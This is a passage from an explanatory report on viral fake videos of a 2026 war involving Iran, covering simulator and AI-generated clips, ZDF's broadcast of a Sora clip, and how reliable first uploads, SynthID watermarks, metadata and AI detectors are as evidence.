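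### Simulator clips shared as shootdowns

The highest view count reported for an aircraft clip from this war is 70 million, for video game footage of an Iranian missile attacking an American fighter. IBTimes UK's *How to Spot Fakes in Iran War Videos* attributes the figure to a BBC News reel on Instagram. The article, written in early March, does not name the game or the first upload, so it is unclear whether this was one of the clips below.

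A 32-second simulator clip shows a fighter twisting away from a missile and escaping. Facebook users shared it from 1 March with text in Filipino praising the skill of American pilots, although one user said the pilot was Israeli. One post received 1.2 million views, and two others received 573,000 between them. VERA Files used a reverse image search to trace the clip to the YouTube channel Creative Comparison, which had posted it on 28 February as a simulation of an American F/A-18 Hornet facing a Soviet-designed air defence system.

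Another simulator fake followed the F-35's emergency landing. A Thai Facebook page about meditation posted a video of a missile hitting a jet and said it matched the reported strike. A news agency also presented the footage as real. Thai PBS's *Video showing F-35 shot down by Iran is actually simulated combat footage* (2026) traced it to a YouTube video uploaded on 8 February 2025, more than a year before the war. The YouTube title described the jet as a Su-57, a Russian stealth fighter, facing Ukrainian missiles. The description listed Arma 3 and two other games as the programs used. Arma 3 also came up in checks of a burning-carrier clip.

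On 3 April the X account GBX Press posted a clip in which an American fighter fails to escape a missile and a pilot parachutes out. The caption began with "BREAKING" and said the Revolutionary Guards had announced the downing of an F-15 on Qeshm Island, in the Strait of Hormuz. The post received tens of thousands of interactions, according to AFP.

The timing made the clip unusually convincing. The day before, Central Command had denied that the Guards had shot down a fighter over Qeshm. In a post reproduced in Versa Tecnologia's *F 15e Down In Iran Rescue Operation Ongoing Updated* (2026), it said that all American fighters were accounted for and that the Guards had made the same false claim at least half a dozen times. Then an F-15E did come down in Iran, which gave people who had learned to distrust the Guards' announcements a good reason to believe one.

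Fact-checkers found several things wrong with the clip. Payne identified the aircraft as an F/A-18, not an F-15, because its two tail fins lean outwards instead of standing straight up. AFP thought the trees looked artificial, and Gizmodo (2026) found an off-screen voice shouting "target hit!" unconvincing. Payne also ran the clip through Hive, which rated it 88.5% likely to be AI-generated, although the evidence of its origin points to a simulator.

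Payne found the same video in a Facebook reel from 5 March, four weeks before Iran shot down the F-15E, so the video could not show that event, however it was made. Based on the date alone, the clip could still have shown something else, such as one of the F-15Es that Kuwait had shot down on 2 March.

AFP found the clip in an Instagram post from 28 February, two days before the incident in Kuwait. The man who posted it described himself as a gaming video creator and wrote in his profile that all his scenes came from a digital flight simulator and involved "no real aircraft or weapons". AFP also found an earlier version on a YouTube channel called Ignite Flux. The channel identified the aircraft in the title as an F/A-18 Hornet, which confirmed Payne's identification, and described the video in the caption as a simulation.

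It is unclear which simulator the maker used. Gizmodo thought the footage came from the Arma series, and Payne suggested Arma 3 or the flight simulator DCS World.

### When the loss is real

Until 3 April, fact-checkers could debunk a video of a jet shot down over Iran by saying that no such shootdown had happened. Afterwards, they had to confirm the event but reject the video, so a news search for the event was no longer enough. Payne found numerous reliable reports of the F-15 shootdown, but when he checked them, none used or mentioned the clip.

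A TikTok clip posted the same day shows how hard this can be. In it, two crew members parachute down after ejecting from a damaged F-15. The caption correctly said that American pilots were down in Iran and that a rescue operation had begun. The action in the video also resembled the real event a few hours earlier, when both crew members ejected.

Thompson examined the clip for Lead Stories while the search for the second airman was still under way. Hive rated it 99.9% likely to be AI-generated, and she concluded it was fake. She also noted that rescuers had recovered only one of the two crew members, but this does not contradict the video, which shows both before any rescue.

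Her only published evidence is therefore one detector score, with no visible error or earlier upload to support it. Her verdict is probably right, because genuine footage of both parachutes would have helped show where the men had landed, and the news organisations following the search would have wanted it. But the evidence is much weaker than for the simulator clip, which showed the wrong aircraft and had a known maker and date.

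Iranian state media first said that the jet was an F-35, but pictures of the debris pointed to an F-15E, and CNN found that an ejection seat in one of them was consistent with that type. The error made it harder to tell real images from fakes, because someone who knew only that the F-35 claim was wrong might have dismissed the real wreckage too. Iranian television also showed footage of an aircraft being hit. Some anonymous researchers called it AI-generated, but Gizmodo could not verify their claim.

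Iran's reward for the missing airman also made false reports of his capture more believable, and people illustrated them with old videos:

- One X user posted blurry film of a person with raised arms in a green field. Shayan Sardarizadeh of the BBC identified it as footage from the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025.
- A Facebook reel showed a genuine captured F-15 pilot, Colonel David Eberly, but Iraq had taken him prisoner in 1991, as Duke found.
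- Another video showed a Libyan soldier making a parachute jump, according to iVerify Pakistan (2026).

The US government had released no photographs of the rescue operation by 6 April, and AI-generated pictures circulated instead, as Briceño (2026) found in *These photos of F-15 airmen being rescued from Iran aren't real*. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, reposted an image of a smiling airman holding an American flag. A detector classified the image as AI-generated, according to Duke.

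In May, Chinese social media users shared a 16-second clip of an A-10 attack plane that had supposedly returned to base with one engine destroyed after taking part in the F-15E rescue. An A-10 was lost on 3 April, but it crashed, which helps to disprove the clip. MEAWW traced a sharper copy to a Douyin account that regularly posts AI-generated videos about the conflict. A black marking on the tail disappears between shots, the numbers on the runway are distorted, and a soldier's arm flaps as he walks. Google's software detected SynthID in the sound. Because SynthID in the sound alone would not prove that the pictures were artificial, the visible errors and the account's history mattered more than they had for the F-35 clip.

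On 9 June, Donald Trump said that Iran had shot down an American Apache helicopter over the Strait of Hormuz. The next day, an X user posted a fake video of a soldier destroying an Apache with a shoulder-fired missile, and the video passed five million views. According to Payne, an Iranian Shahed drone had hit the real helicopter, so the video showed the wrong weapon.

Modern Ghana's *Viral video of Iran downing US helicopter was generated by AI* (2026) lists further errors. The supposedly Iranian soldier has an American flag on his shoulder. His launcher has one grip, while Iran's Misagh-1 has two. The helicopter has two weapon mounts, while an Apache has four. A viewer can spot the flag by pausing the video, but needs reference photographs to check the launcher and the helicopter.

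### The B-52 in July

In July 2026, after heavy fighting resumed, a video that appeared to show an Iranian missile destroying an American B-52 bomber passed three million views on X, where a pro-Iranian account helped spread it. France 24's *No, this video does not show Iran downing a US B-52 bomber* (2026) concluded that it was AI-generated.

B-52s are large and relatively vulnerable to air defences, and they had been flying missions over Iran since about the end of March. A B-52 had also crashed in California on 15 June, during a flight from Edwards Air Force Base, so anyone who vaguely remembered news of a lost B-52 that summer was remembering a real accident. After that crash, people had already shared AI-generated pictures and an old crash video, which received more than a million views, according to PolitiFact.

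Payne examined a clip of a missile chasing and destroying a B-52, which an X user posted on 18 July. It may be the same video, but he thought it probably came from a flight simulator or a game such as War Thunder. The flames stay fixed to the aircraft instead of streaming behind it, the bomber breaks into clean pieces with flat inner surfaces, and the camera follows it too smoothly for footage shot from far away. Payne found no credible report that Iran had shot down a B-52, and the October list of American losses does not include one.

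## Weeping Israeli soldiers

In March 2026, a video of Israeli soldiers crying behind a wall drew more than 1.6 million views on X. The German public broadcaster ZDF found that the clip was AI-generated, according to Chu's *News Analysis*, which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua published on 19 March.

Four days later, NewsMeter published Naik's *Israeli soldiers cry on battlefield amid Iranian strikes?* (2026), which fact-checked what was probably the same clip. Naik described a group of soldiers trembling and crying inside what looks like a high-rise building in a war zone, as if missiles were landing nearby.

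The captions mocked the soldiers as unfit for combat. One X user wrote, "Israeli forces when they're told to fight men, and not women and children". This is a common form of internet joke, with no date, place or unit. People could share the video to insult the Israeli army without believing it was real, so the view count is an especially poor guide to how many people it deceived.

ZDF and Naik probably examined the same clip. Both checked a video of weeping soldiers that was spreading on X that month, and both noticed an Israeli flag patch that is visible in one part of the video and missing in another. Their descriptions of the setting sound different, but soldiers can crouch behind a wall inside a high-rise. The match is not certain because Naik did not mention ZDF's investigation, the 1.6 million views or the lettering that ZDF examined on the patch. Several similar clips were also circulating,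 and vanishing patches are a common error in generated video.

### The patch, the hands and the sound

A soldier wears the flag patch in one scene, and in another the patch is gone. This alone would not prove that AI generated the clip. Many uniform patches are removable, and a staged film with actors could contain the same mistake if the crew shot the scenes at different times.

The lettering on the patch, which ZDF found to be meaningless, is harder to explain. Such lettering is common in generated video because a program can imitate the shapes of letters without forming words. Blur can make real writing unreadable, but it doesn't usually produce clear letters that mean nothing. Chu did not reproduce the lettering or describe how sharp it was.

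Naik's best evidence was that a soldier's fingers seem to merge or change shape around the gun, which would not happen in a staged film. Naik also thought the weapon looked unrealistic, but a prop might too. The observation that the crying seemed unnatural and repetitive is weaker still, because real sobbing is repetitive and people react to danger differently.

Naik also ran the video through DeepFake-O-Meter, and three of its detectors gave a high probability that it was AI-generated. Naik did not publish their scores or say whether other detectors gave lower ones.

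Some viewers had doubts without using any tools. Chu reported that comments under the X post pointed to inconsistencies in the uniforms, sound effects and firearms, but gave no details. Israel has conscription, so many people know its army's equipment from their own service and might recognise a wrong rifle faster than a journalist would. But commenters can be mistaken or may want to defend the army. Neither Chu nor Naik reported comparing the equipment with dated photographs, which would have tested the comments.

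They also did not report a first upload, a maker's label or a SynthID test. The published evidence against the clip therefore consists almost entirely of visual errors.

### Why a crying soldier is hard to disprove

Anyone in Dubai could see that the Burj Khalifa had not burned, but nobody has identified a place in the video of the soldiers that could be checked in the same way. Governments and journalists count lost warships and aircraft, but there is no public record of soldiers who have cried. The lack of a second video also means very little, because a few men could break down inside a damaged building without anyone else filming them.

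An official denial would not have helped much either, because the Israeli army has an interest in hiding low morale. It also could not credibly claim that none of its soldiers had cried during the war, since soldiers cry in every war. This makes the video more believable, and proving it fake would not show that Israeli morale was good.

An emotional scene is easier to check when it includes details that are documented elsewhere. In March, PolitiFact (2026) examined a video of a toddler crying over the flag-draped coffin of an American service member killed in the war. Thirteen had died by then, and the military had returned the remains of seven. News reports showed that at least three of those seven had children, but none had a toddler. Experts and detectors also identified the video as AI-generated, but the information about the families was already strong evidence that it was fake.

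DW found similar clues when it checked a video about the war in Ukraine in November 2025. In the video, a tearful young man in a military vehicle says he is 23, the army has mobilised him and he is on his way to the town of Chasiv Yar. But Ukraine's minimum age for conscription was 25. A facial recognition search also matched the man to Vladimir Ivanov, a Russian streamer from St Petersburg. DW traced the clip to a deleted TikTok account, @fantomoko, which had posted dozens of similar videos, some with a visible Sora watermark.

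Neither Chu nor Naik reported that the Israeli soldiers give a name, an age or a destination. A face search might have helped only if the maker had used a real person's face. GADMO's *Weeping soldiers, allegations of desertion* (2026), an AFP investigation for a German-Austrian fact-checking network, reports that pro-Russian fakers increasingly use AI-generated faces or people from commercial picture libraries, which helps them avoid lawsuits and quick removal. A search for an invented face may find nothing, or only a lookalike.

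A watermark can prove that a video is AI-generated even when the scene contains nothing to look up. On 29 March, an X user posted a 16-second video that supposedly showed Israeli soldiers captured by Iranian forces. In it, men in uniform stand on a sandy coast with their hands tied behind their backs. The post received more than 15,000 likes within three days. Annie Lab's *False* (2026) reports that the footage contained a SynthID watermark. Another post presented the same men as 43 Americans captured in the Strait of Hormuz, although they wear Israeli flag patches.

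### The soldier who begged Iran to stop

Fake videos of weeping Israeli soldiers had already appeared during the twelve-day war of June 2025. Alt News described a viral clip in which a soldier weeps into the camera while injured comrades lie in the rubble behind him. He begs Iran to stop its attacks, says half of Israel is gone, and surrenders.

Facebook users in the Philippines shared the clip on 16 and 17 June, and one of them wrote that the surrender was pitiful. VERA Files counted about 52,700 reactions and 14,200 shares across the Facebook posts. It traced earlier copies to a YouTube channel called Our.thoughts and a TikTok user called Jax Teller Motivation. The full video had a Google Veo watermark in the bottom right corner, but some people cropped it out before reposting the video.

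Newschecker, an Indian fact-checking site, also found the Veo watermark. Hive Moderation rated the clip 88% likely to be AI-generated when Newschecker tested it and 100% when VERA Files did. The two teams may have tested different copies.

Even without a watermark, this clip would have been easier to refute than the one from March 2026. A national surrender is public, and the destruction of half a country would be impossible to hide. VERA Files found no official report that Israel had surrendered. In that war, Donald Trump had demanded that Iran surrender.

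Similar videos showed weeping civilians. In one that Soch Fact Check examined, a man cries and says, "Iran, please stop. We lose; you win." In another, an elderly man asks Muslims for forgiveness in front of a reporter. Like the soldier's plea, these scenes made Israel look already beaten, while the captions from March 2026 portrayed its soldiers as cowards.

### The same scene in Ukraine

From November 2025, many AI-generated videos showed Ukrainian soldiers crying, deserting or begging not to go to the front. AFP examined more than 70 accounts that had shared such videos and images in German, French, Polish and Slovak. Most of the supposed phone footage seemed to come from Sora 2, and AFP found many tutorials, especially in Russian, on removing the tool's watermark.

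Roland Imhoff, a social psychologist at the University of Mainz, told AFP that the videos were meant to wear down Ukraine and its foreign supporters. The accounts that spread them were mainly pro-Russian, but it was unclear who had made them. Alice Lee of NewsGuard thought similarities between the clips might point to coordination, though there was no clear evidence of it. She also said some users might simply want to earn money from TikTok videos. Pro-Ukrainian accounts also posted AI-generated clips of supposed Russian soldiers complaining about their equipment.

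Nobody has publicly identified the maker of the weeping soldiers video, so the motive for making it is uncertain. The mocking captions show why some people shared the clip, but its maker may have wanted to spread propaganda, attract followers or make a joke.

### Weeping American soldiers

Fakes of crying American soldiers circulated from the first days of the Iran war. Lead Stories examined an Indonesian Instagram post from 1 March that presented a sobbing soldier as evidence of emotional stress among American troops in the Gulf. On 2 March, *AI Video Shared As US Soldier Crying After Iran Missile Attack* (Das, 2026) debunked a clip of an American weeping amid rubble. On 3 March, *US soldier crying on battlefield, Riyadh US embassy destroyed* (Adhikari, 2026) debunked a video of American soldiers supposedly crying about their deployment.

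A later clip had a much larger reported audience than the footage of weeping Israeli soldiers. In it, a woman in American uniform cries in front of rising smoke and a stalled vehicle, saying that she misses her family every day but is still serving her country. War-focused X accounts shared it in early April, and one post received 4.4 million views. The caption on another post, from 4 April, attributed an explicit anti-war message to her.

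In *Does this video show a US soldier crying*, Tuquero (2026) found that the stars on the woman's flag patches change in shape, number and direction. Marks that look like moles on her neck also disappear and come back. These marks are particularly useful evidence because a change of clothes between scenes could explain a missing patch but not a missing mole.

Other creators used videos of crying soldiers to gain followers. *Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated* (Tuquero, 2026) describes a woman in uniform in a frozen landscape who tells her parents that she is soaked but standing her ground, then asks whether she has earned "your follow and your thumbs up yet". In a video from 12 April, another supposed soldier tells her father that it is almost Christmas and asks him to tap "the little red plus" on her profile. The name on her uniform is gibberish, and the abbreviation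 "U.S." has three full stops.

Tuquero found at least 11 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube that mainly posted AI-generated videos of American service members. The accounts had more than 174,000 followers and 24.9 million views in total. Many reused the same background and script with different people, for example showing different women crying in front of smoke with jets overhead. One TikTok video, with more than 764,000 views, shows a man saying goodbye to a fallen comrade in front of a flag-draped coffin.

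This repetition lets investigators check the account as well as the clip. A real soldier might post one tearful message, but an account on which a series of strangers recite nearly the same message is probably using a generator. Some of the accounts were created around the start of the war and had posted steadily since. Nobody has reported the first upload of the weeping Israelis, so investigators can't check the original account in this way.

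Gregory Daddis, a historian at Texas A&M University who served in the US Army for 26 years, noticed that several of the supposed soldiers had rank badges that were inaccurate or in the wrong place. On a combat uniform, the badge belongs in the middle of the chest. He was also suspicious of women who had muddy, scratched faces but almost perfectly waxed eyebrows.

Some videos were labelled as AI-generated, but commenters still seemed to believe them. The accounts could profit by earning money for engagement or by sending viewers to other websites. In one video, a weeping soldier advertised a "shop link", but the account's profile did not contain one. A Facebook page called Brave Marine, with 31,000 followers, linked to a site with job listings for a maritime company. The site was registered with a phone number that had previously been connected to fraud campaigns.

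Tuquero asked the platforms about the accounts, all of which were unavailable by 15 April. Facebook said the pages it removed had not been earning money through Facebook's own schemes. Removing accounts doesn't remove copies that other people have saved. Full Fact's *Video compilation includes fake video of crying Ukrainian soldier shared on Facebook* (2026) reported in September that another fake from this genre was circulating again.

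### ZDF's own AI clip

On Sunday 15 February, about a month before Chu reported its findings on the weeping soldiers, ZDF's evening news programme *heute journal* broadcast an AI-generated video as real. The scene appeared in a report on raids by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and seemed to show officers separating a mother from her children. The watermark of OpenAI's Sora was clearly visible, according to *ZDF*, an article on the German technology news site heise online. The scene also had blurred details, an invented official crest and a generic uniform.

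Another clip in the same report was real but misleading. It showed local police in Florida taking a child away in 2022, not the recent ICE raids.

The presenter had introduced the report by saying that not all the videos of ICE operations on the internet were real, "but very many are". The report then showed the Sora clip without a label while the narrator said that officers were taking children from their parents. The evidence that the clip was AI-generated was printed on the picture, so ZDF could have avoided this mistake without a detector or a reverse image search.

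ZDF's explanation changed over the next two days. On Monday it blamed a technical error, saying a label for the AI-generated images had been lost when the report was transferred. A spokesperson told heise online that the report showed how both real and AI-generated images create a climate of fear, although the report did not discuss fake images. When ZDF put the report back online, it had removed both clips instead of adding a label. On Tuesday it apologised and took the report down from all its platforms.

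A label would not have solved the problem, because ZDF's rules do not allow AI-generated images of people and events in news coverage. Briegleb quotes ZDF's later admission of this in *The AI images in the "heute journal" are a serious breach*.

On 20 February, ZDF recalled its New York correspondent, Nicola Albrecht, who it said had used video taken from the internet. ZDF's editor-in-chief, Bettina Schausten, said the damage was "considerable" and the credibility of its reporting was at stake, according to The Local's *German broadcaster recalls correspondent over AI-generated images* (2026). Chu wrote that ZDF later dismissed Albrecht, but reports from the week of the recall do not mention a dismissal.

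It is still unclear who put the false pictures into the report. Albrecht's original version, which ZDF broadcast on 13 February, was accurate. Briegleb compared the two versions and found that the AI clip had replaced authentic footage within two days. He suspected that the *heute journal* editors had made the change to make the report more emotional. ZDF blamed carelessness by the author and insufficient checks by the editors.

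The affair also caused conflict inside ZDF. Somebody recorded an internal crisis meeting, and the news portal Nius published excerpts. Almost 600 employees liked an intranet comment criticising the leaker, according to osna.fm's *ZDF Employees Protest After Internal AI Leak, Rally Against Anonymous Insider*.

ZDF's director, Norbert Himmler, promised to overhaul its verification procedures. The broadcaster's Television Council re-elected him with 48 of 53 votes, as osna.fm's *Himmler Re‑elected as ZDF Director Amid AI‑Video Scandal, Vows Comprehensive Verification Overhaul* reports. At the same meeting, Nathanael Liminski, the media minister of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, said that pictures without authentic originals should not appear in the news. That rule would have excluded the Sora clip, as well as the video of the weeping Israeli soldiers even if nobody had noticed the patch.

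## How strong each kind of proof was

The published evidence against these clips varied widely in strength. The maker of the Tel Aviv skyline clip wrote that it was AI-generated, whereas the only published evidence against a video of two airmen parachuting from an F-15 was a single detector score. In the table, "decisive" means that the evidence would have been enough on its own to reject the clip, or at least its caption.

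| Clip | Decisive evidence | Supporting evidence | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tel Aviv skyline | The maker's AI notice on the first upload | Prompt-like caption, deformed cars and solar panels, detectors | Which program made it |
| Tel Aviv marina | A coastline unlike that of the real marina | Bang and flash at the same instant, missing reflection | The maker and first upload |
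| Burj Khalifa in flames | Later photographs of the undamaged tower | People merging in the crowd, detectors | Whether the parodist made it, and with which program |
| Carrier clip marked "96_W6" | A deck unlike the one in press photographs | Fused aircraft, no witnesses | Whether it came from AI or a game |
| Carrier clip from August 2025 | The maker's statement that it was AI-generated, six months before the war | Unnatural smoke, a detector | Very little |
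| B-2 on a truck | A wingspan about a seventh of the real one | No report of a lost B-2, a detector | The maker and program |
| F-35 by torchlight | SynthID in both picture and sound | The real jet had landed | The first upload |
| F-15 over Qeshm | A simulator video posted on 28 February | The wrong type of aircraft | Which simulator |
| F-15 crew parachuting | None | One detector score of 99.9% | The maker, the program and the first upload |
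| Weeping Israeli soldiers | Fingers changing shape around a gun, meaningless lettering | Vanishing flag patch, detectors | The maker, and whether both checks concerned the same clip |

Fact-checkers ran detectors on most of these clips, but no score was good enough for the "decisive" column.

### First uploads

A first upload is the best evidence when the maker labelled the clip as AI or posted it before the event it supposedly shows. A label shows how the clip was made, while an early date shows only that the caption is false. However, an early date can disprove the caption on AI-generated video, game footage or authentic film equally well, without anyone having to interpret the picture. So little about the carrier clip from August 2025 is in doubt because it had both a label and an early date.

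Some makers even publish their prompt. In June 2025, an X post captioned "This is not AI. This is Tel Aviv" showed a picture of missiles over the city and got more than 18,000 shares. Full Fact traced the picture to Mhamad Yusif, a digital creator whose name appeared at the top and bottom of the full image but was cropped out of copies shared as real. In a comment on his own post, Yusif had quoted what seems to be the prompt. It described "glowing fiery trails" resembling a meteor shower over a modern city at night, and did not include the word "missile" or the name Tel Aviv.

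Labels can be false too, so a label is most convincing when it appears on the earliest copy and the picture also contains errors. A search finds only the earliest surviving copy. For the 96_W6 clip, the search ended at two accounts with no visible posts.

### Comparison with real photographs

Comparing a clip with photographs or maps shows whether the scene is real, which is what most viewers want to know, but not how someone made the clip. Game footage and real footage of a different ship would both fail to match.

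How a fake was made could affect whether X punished the account that posted it. On 3 March, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced penalties for unlabelled AI-generated videos of armed conflict. Gizmodo noted that it was unclear whether the penalties would also apply to other kinds of fake video. PolitiFact's comparison of the deck proved that the 96_W6 clip did not show the Lincoln, but it could not have proved that the clip was AI-generated and therefore broke this rule.

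A match with the real ship or place is much weaker evidence than a mismatch. Someone who gives a generator a genuine photograph of the Lincoln will get the right deck, at least in the opening frames. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built the test collection for *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* by taking the first frame of each of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises and having nine generators continue the scene. A checker who compared only the buildings or the coastline could easily pass such a clip as authentic, because the fake part is what happens after the first frame.

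### SynthID and the Burj Al Arab clip

A positive SynthID result is strong evidence that an AI tool produced or altered the file, since ordinary footage is very unlikely to contain the watermark by chance. A Google spokesperson told Full Fact that a detected watermark meant an image had been "generated or modified with AI", but that Google could not confirm how or to what degree. So a press photograph brightened with Gemini could give the same result as an invented scene.

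Failing to find a SynthID watermark rules out much less than finding one. On 11 March, a YouTube channel posted a video of the Burj Al Arab hotel titled "DRONE VS Jumeirah Burj Al Arab Footage Leaked". The description praised the hotel's design and did not mention Iran. In *Video Does NOT Show Burj Al Arab In Jumeirah Burning*, Payne asked Gemini to look for SynthID, and it found none. Yet the description included YouTube's notice for altered or synthetic content, which means that the pictures or sound were significantly edited or digitally generated.

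Gemini's response also listed fire and smoke that looked too uniform, a lack of realistic reflections in the glass, and projectile trails that were too clean. These points are subjective, but a viewer can check them against the video. Hive scored the clip 100% for AI generation, but Payne's headline called it CGI (computer-generated imagery), which an artist can make with ordinary animation software. The notice on YouTube covers both. The evidence shows that the footage is artificial, but not which technique produced it.

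The missing watermark doesn't rule out Google's tools either. In a review of detection tools after the summer of 2026, EBU (2026) warned that heavy compression, filters or edits could make SynthID hard to detect. Its staff had seen the detector fail on a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. People have also published programs that they say remove the watermark.

OpenAI began adding Google's SynthID watermark to images in May 2026 and to supported audio in July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). OpenAI's public checker accepts images, audio files and PDFs but not video, so some journalists upload screenshots from a clip. This method doesn't help with the March fakes, because OpenAI's tools were not yet adding the watermark.

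Other companies, including Meta and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, released tools that summer to detect their own AI output. Reuters found in July that Meta's tool missed some of Meta's own AI images after they were cropped, which is one of the most common edits people make before reposting a picture.

### The metadata in Sora videos

Bier also said that X had found Sora metadata in several fake war videos. OpenAI adds Content Credentials to Sora videos, a standard record of which program made the file, with a cryptographic signature that lets software detect changes to the record. Bier did not say whether X had found signed credentials or some other trace. A valid signature would be stronger evidence than any detector score, because a forger would need the secret signing key, whereas anyone can edit an unsigned text field.

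Outsiders could not easily repeat X's finding. OpenAI lists uploads, downloads, resizing, format changes and screenshots among the ways a file can lose its metadata. X receives the file as the user sends it, while fact-checkers usually have to work with the copy X displays publicly. X may therefore have had excellent evidence about particular clips, but it did not publish a list of them.

The method also misses anyone who reposts a clip from another platform that has already removed the metadata. When the Sora app launched in autumn 2025, The Washington Post tested how platforms handled Content Credentials, which OpenAI had called an "industry standard signature". The tests showed that the industry was not using the standard, according to the article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. A journalist at Indicator, a publication about digital deception, also cropped Sora's visible moving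 watermark out of a fake fire video and uploaded the video to Instagram, LinkedIn and YouTube, none of which labelled it.

### Why a 99% score is not a 99% chance

A detector scores only the file, but the chance that a flagged clip is fake also depends on how common fakes are among the clips being checked.

Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 clips with a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real clips. If 300 of the clips are fake, the detector flags an average of 285 fakes and 35 real clips. If only 50 are fake, it flags an average of 47.5 fakes and 47.5 real clips.

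| | 300 fakes in 1,000 clips | 50 fakes in 1,000 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes correctly flagged | 285 | 47.5 |
| Real clips wrongly flagged | 35 | 47.5 |
| Share of flagged clips that are fake | 89% | 50% |

Both columns use the same detector. If *p* is the proportion of clips that are fake, the share of flagged clips that are fake is 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)).

A score of 99% needs the same correction. Suppose a detector is tested on equal numbers of real and fake clips, and 99 of every 100 clips it scores at 99% are fake. In a newsroom where only one clip in 20 is fake, that figure falls to about 84 in 100. Commercial detectors may not be this well calibrated, and fact-checkers who quote their scores rarely say what mix of real and fake clips the developers used.

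Nobody knows what proportion of war videos are fake, but article counts from the European Digital Media Observatory's (EDMO) fact-checking network give a rough guide. EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) reports that 338 of the network's 1,690 articles in March, or 20%, concerned AI-made or AI-altered content. EDMO's *Monthly Report no. 1* (2026) gives 210 of 1,361, or 15%, for June. With the hypothetical detector, 83% of flagged items would be fake at the March rate and 78% at the June rate. These figures are only illustrations because the articles cover all subjects and include still pictures, and fact-checkers choose what to examine.

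A high score means more when other evidence also suggests a clip is fake. A clip with a deformed car and no known source, for example, is much more likely to be fake than a clip picked at random. A second detector can also help. If its errors were unrelated to the first one's, flags from both would raise the 50% in the example to 95%. But detectors often look for similar traces, and the same blurry copy can mislead several of them.

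### Detectors on compressed and reposted video

By the time a fact-checker sees a war video, several people may have downloaded and reposted it. Each platform compresses the file again, which removes fine detail that viewers hardly notice. Some detectors depend on that detail because generators leave faint patterns in it.

In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested how well 18 detectors work on compressed clips. They used 10,000 clips, about 70% of them AI-made or AI-altered, and compressed each one between one and 20 times to imitate platforms such as X, TikTok and WhatsApp. When set to wrongly flag 1% of real clips, no detector caught more than 15% of the fakes. WaveRep, the best at that setting, did well before compression but was close to guessing after five rounds.

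With WaveRep's 14.1% detection rate, a newsroom with 300 fakes among 1,000 clips would catch about 42 of them and wrongly flag seven real clips. Most of the flags would be right, but the detector would miss the other 258 fakes. A low score from such a detector is therefore very poor evidence that a video is real.

Some detectors made the opposite error with genuine phone footage. They were much more likely to call a real video fake if it had autofocus problems, grain from low light or skewed fast-moving objects. One detector, D3, had a false-alarm rate 39 percentage points higher on such footage. Some detectors built on AI models that interpret the scene missed more fakes than usual in war, crime and disaster clips. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because poor quality and chaotic movement look normal in footage of such events.

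Liang and colleagues used 17,886 clips, including output from commercial generators such as Seedance 2.0 and Kling. They set seven older-style detectors to wrongly flag 5% of real clips. On average, these detectors caught 6.7% of the fakes from open-source generators and 4.4% of those from commercial ones. These rates are so close to 5% that a flag is almost no evidence that a clip is fake.

In a smaller test, the team compressed the clips, halved their resolution, reduced them to eight frames a second and added a fake news-outlet badge. Detectors trained specially for AI video caught 46.0% of the fakes before these changes and 1.4% afterwards. Eight frames a second is harsher than most reposting, so 1.4% is close to a worst case. But compression alone reduced the detection rate to 29.9%, and adding only the badge to the compressed clips reduced it to 14.0%.

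Reducing the frame rate can also make a detector flag real clips as fake. In *Where the Real Clips Came From* (2026), one detector wrongly flagged 4% of real clips in their original form. Compressing the clips again made little difference, but compressing them and reducing the frame rate to eight frames a second raised the share to 78%.

Some newer detectors work better on video that has undergone ordinary compression. *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) tested one on clips compressed at three strengths, and its average AUC stayed above 92% at the strongest. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real clip, so guessing gives 50%. The test used different clips and compressed them only once, so the result does not contradict the collapse after repeated reposting.

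None of these academic tests covered Hive or Sightengine, the commercial detectors that fact-checkers used most in March. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) reports more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots. Few could analyse video, and those that could had mixed results. The tools were generally better at recognising real material than fakes and did well on real videos, including iPhone recordings and downloaded news clips.

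Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five commercial tools for NewsGuard on 15 genuine pictures connected with the Iran war. Across all the checks, the tools wrongly flagged a picture as AI-generated 13.33% of the time. ScamAI flagged six pictures, ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one, while Hive and Sightengine flagged none. Fifteen pictures are too few to show that a tool is reliable, since a tool that wrongly flags one real picture in ten would still get all 15 right about a fifth of the time. Blachez and colleagues also report that Hive gave a genuine video of Netanyahu in a café an AI score of 96.9%.

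NewsGuard's team also used AI to change the meaning of the 15 pictures, for example by making a ship appear to sink. Sightengine detected only five of the altered versions. Hive's result is unclear because the report gives it as both nine pictures and 73.33%, which would be eleven. In an earlier test in *Can VLMs Detect and Localize Fine-Grained AI-Edited Images?* (2025), Hive caught 55 of 100 AI-edited images. Hive may do well on genuine photographs partly because it is less likely to flag pictures that are mostly real.

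Using more tools often gave conflicting results. On 35 of NewsGuard's 45 pictures, which included lightly retouched versions, at least one of the five tools gave a different result from the rest. More worryingly, most detectors were sometimes wrong about the same image. In *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), a test using images of public events, 37% of the AI-made or AI-edited images passed as real with at least three quarters of the detectors.

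The scores from the war itself were also uneven. Hive gave the skyline clip 98.3% in Malashenko's check and 99.3% in BOOM's, perhaps because they uploaded different copies. It gave only 67.7% to the night-time clip that Thompson judged to be AI-generated, but 88.5% to footage of a jet over Qeshm that came from a simulator. Someone who trusted the scores alone would have thought the simulator footage more likely to be AI-generated than the night-time clip.

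### Artefacts and the human eye

Visual artefacts decided several cases in March where nobody found a labelled upload or a watermark. Antennas fell before the missile arrived, a small building crumbled and then stood intact, and a soldier's fingers changed shape around a gun. These are all hard to explain as camera faults. The strongest artefacts show a solid object changing without a cause. Smooth skin, odd smoke and "unnatural" crying are much weaker evidence, because compression can smooth skin, weather affects how smoke looks, and people cry in different ways.

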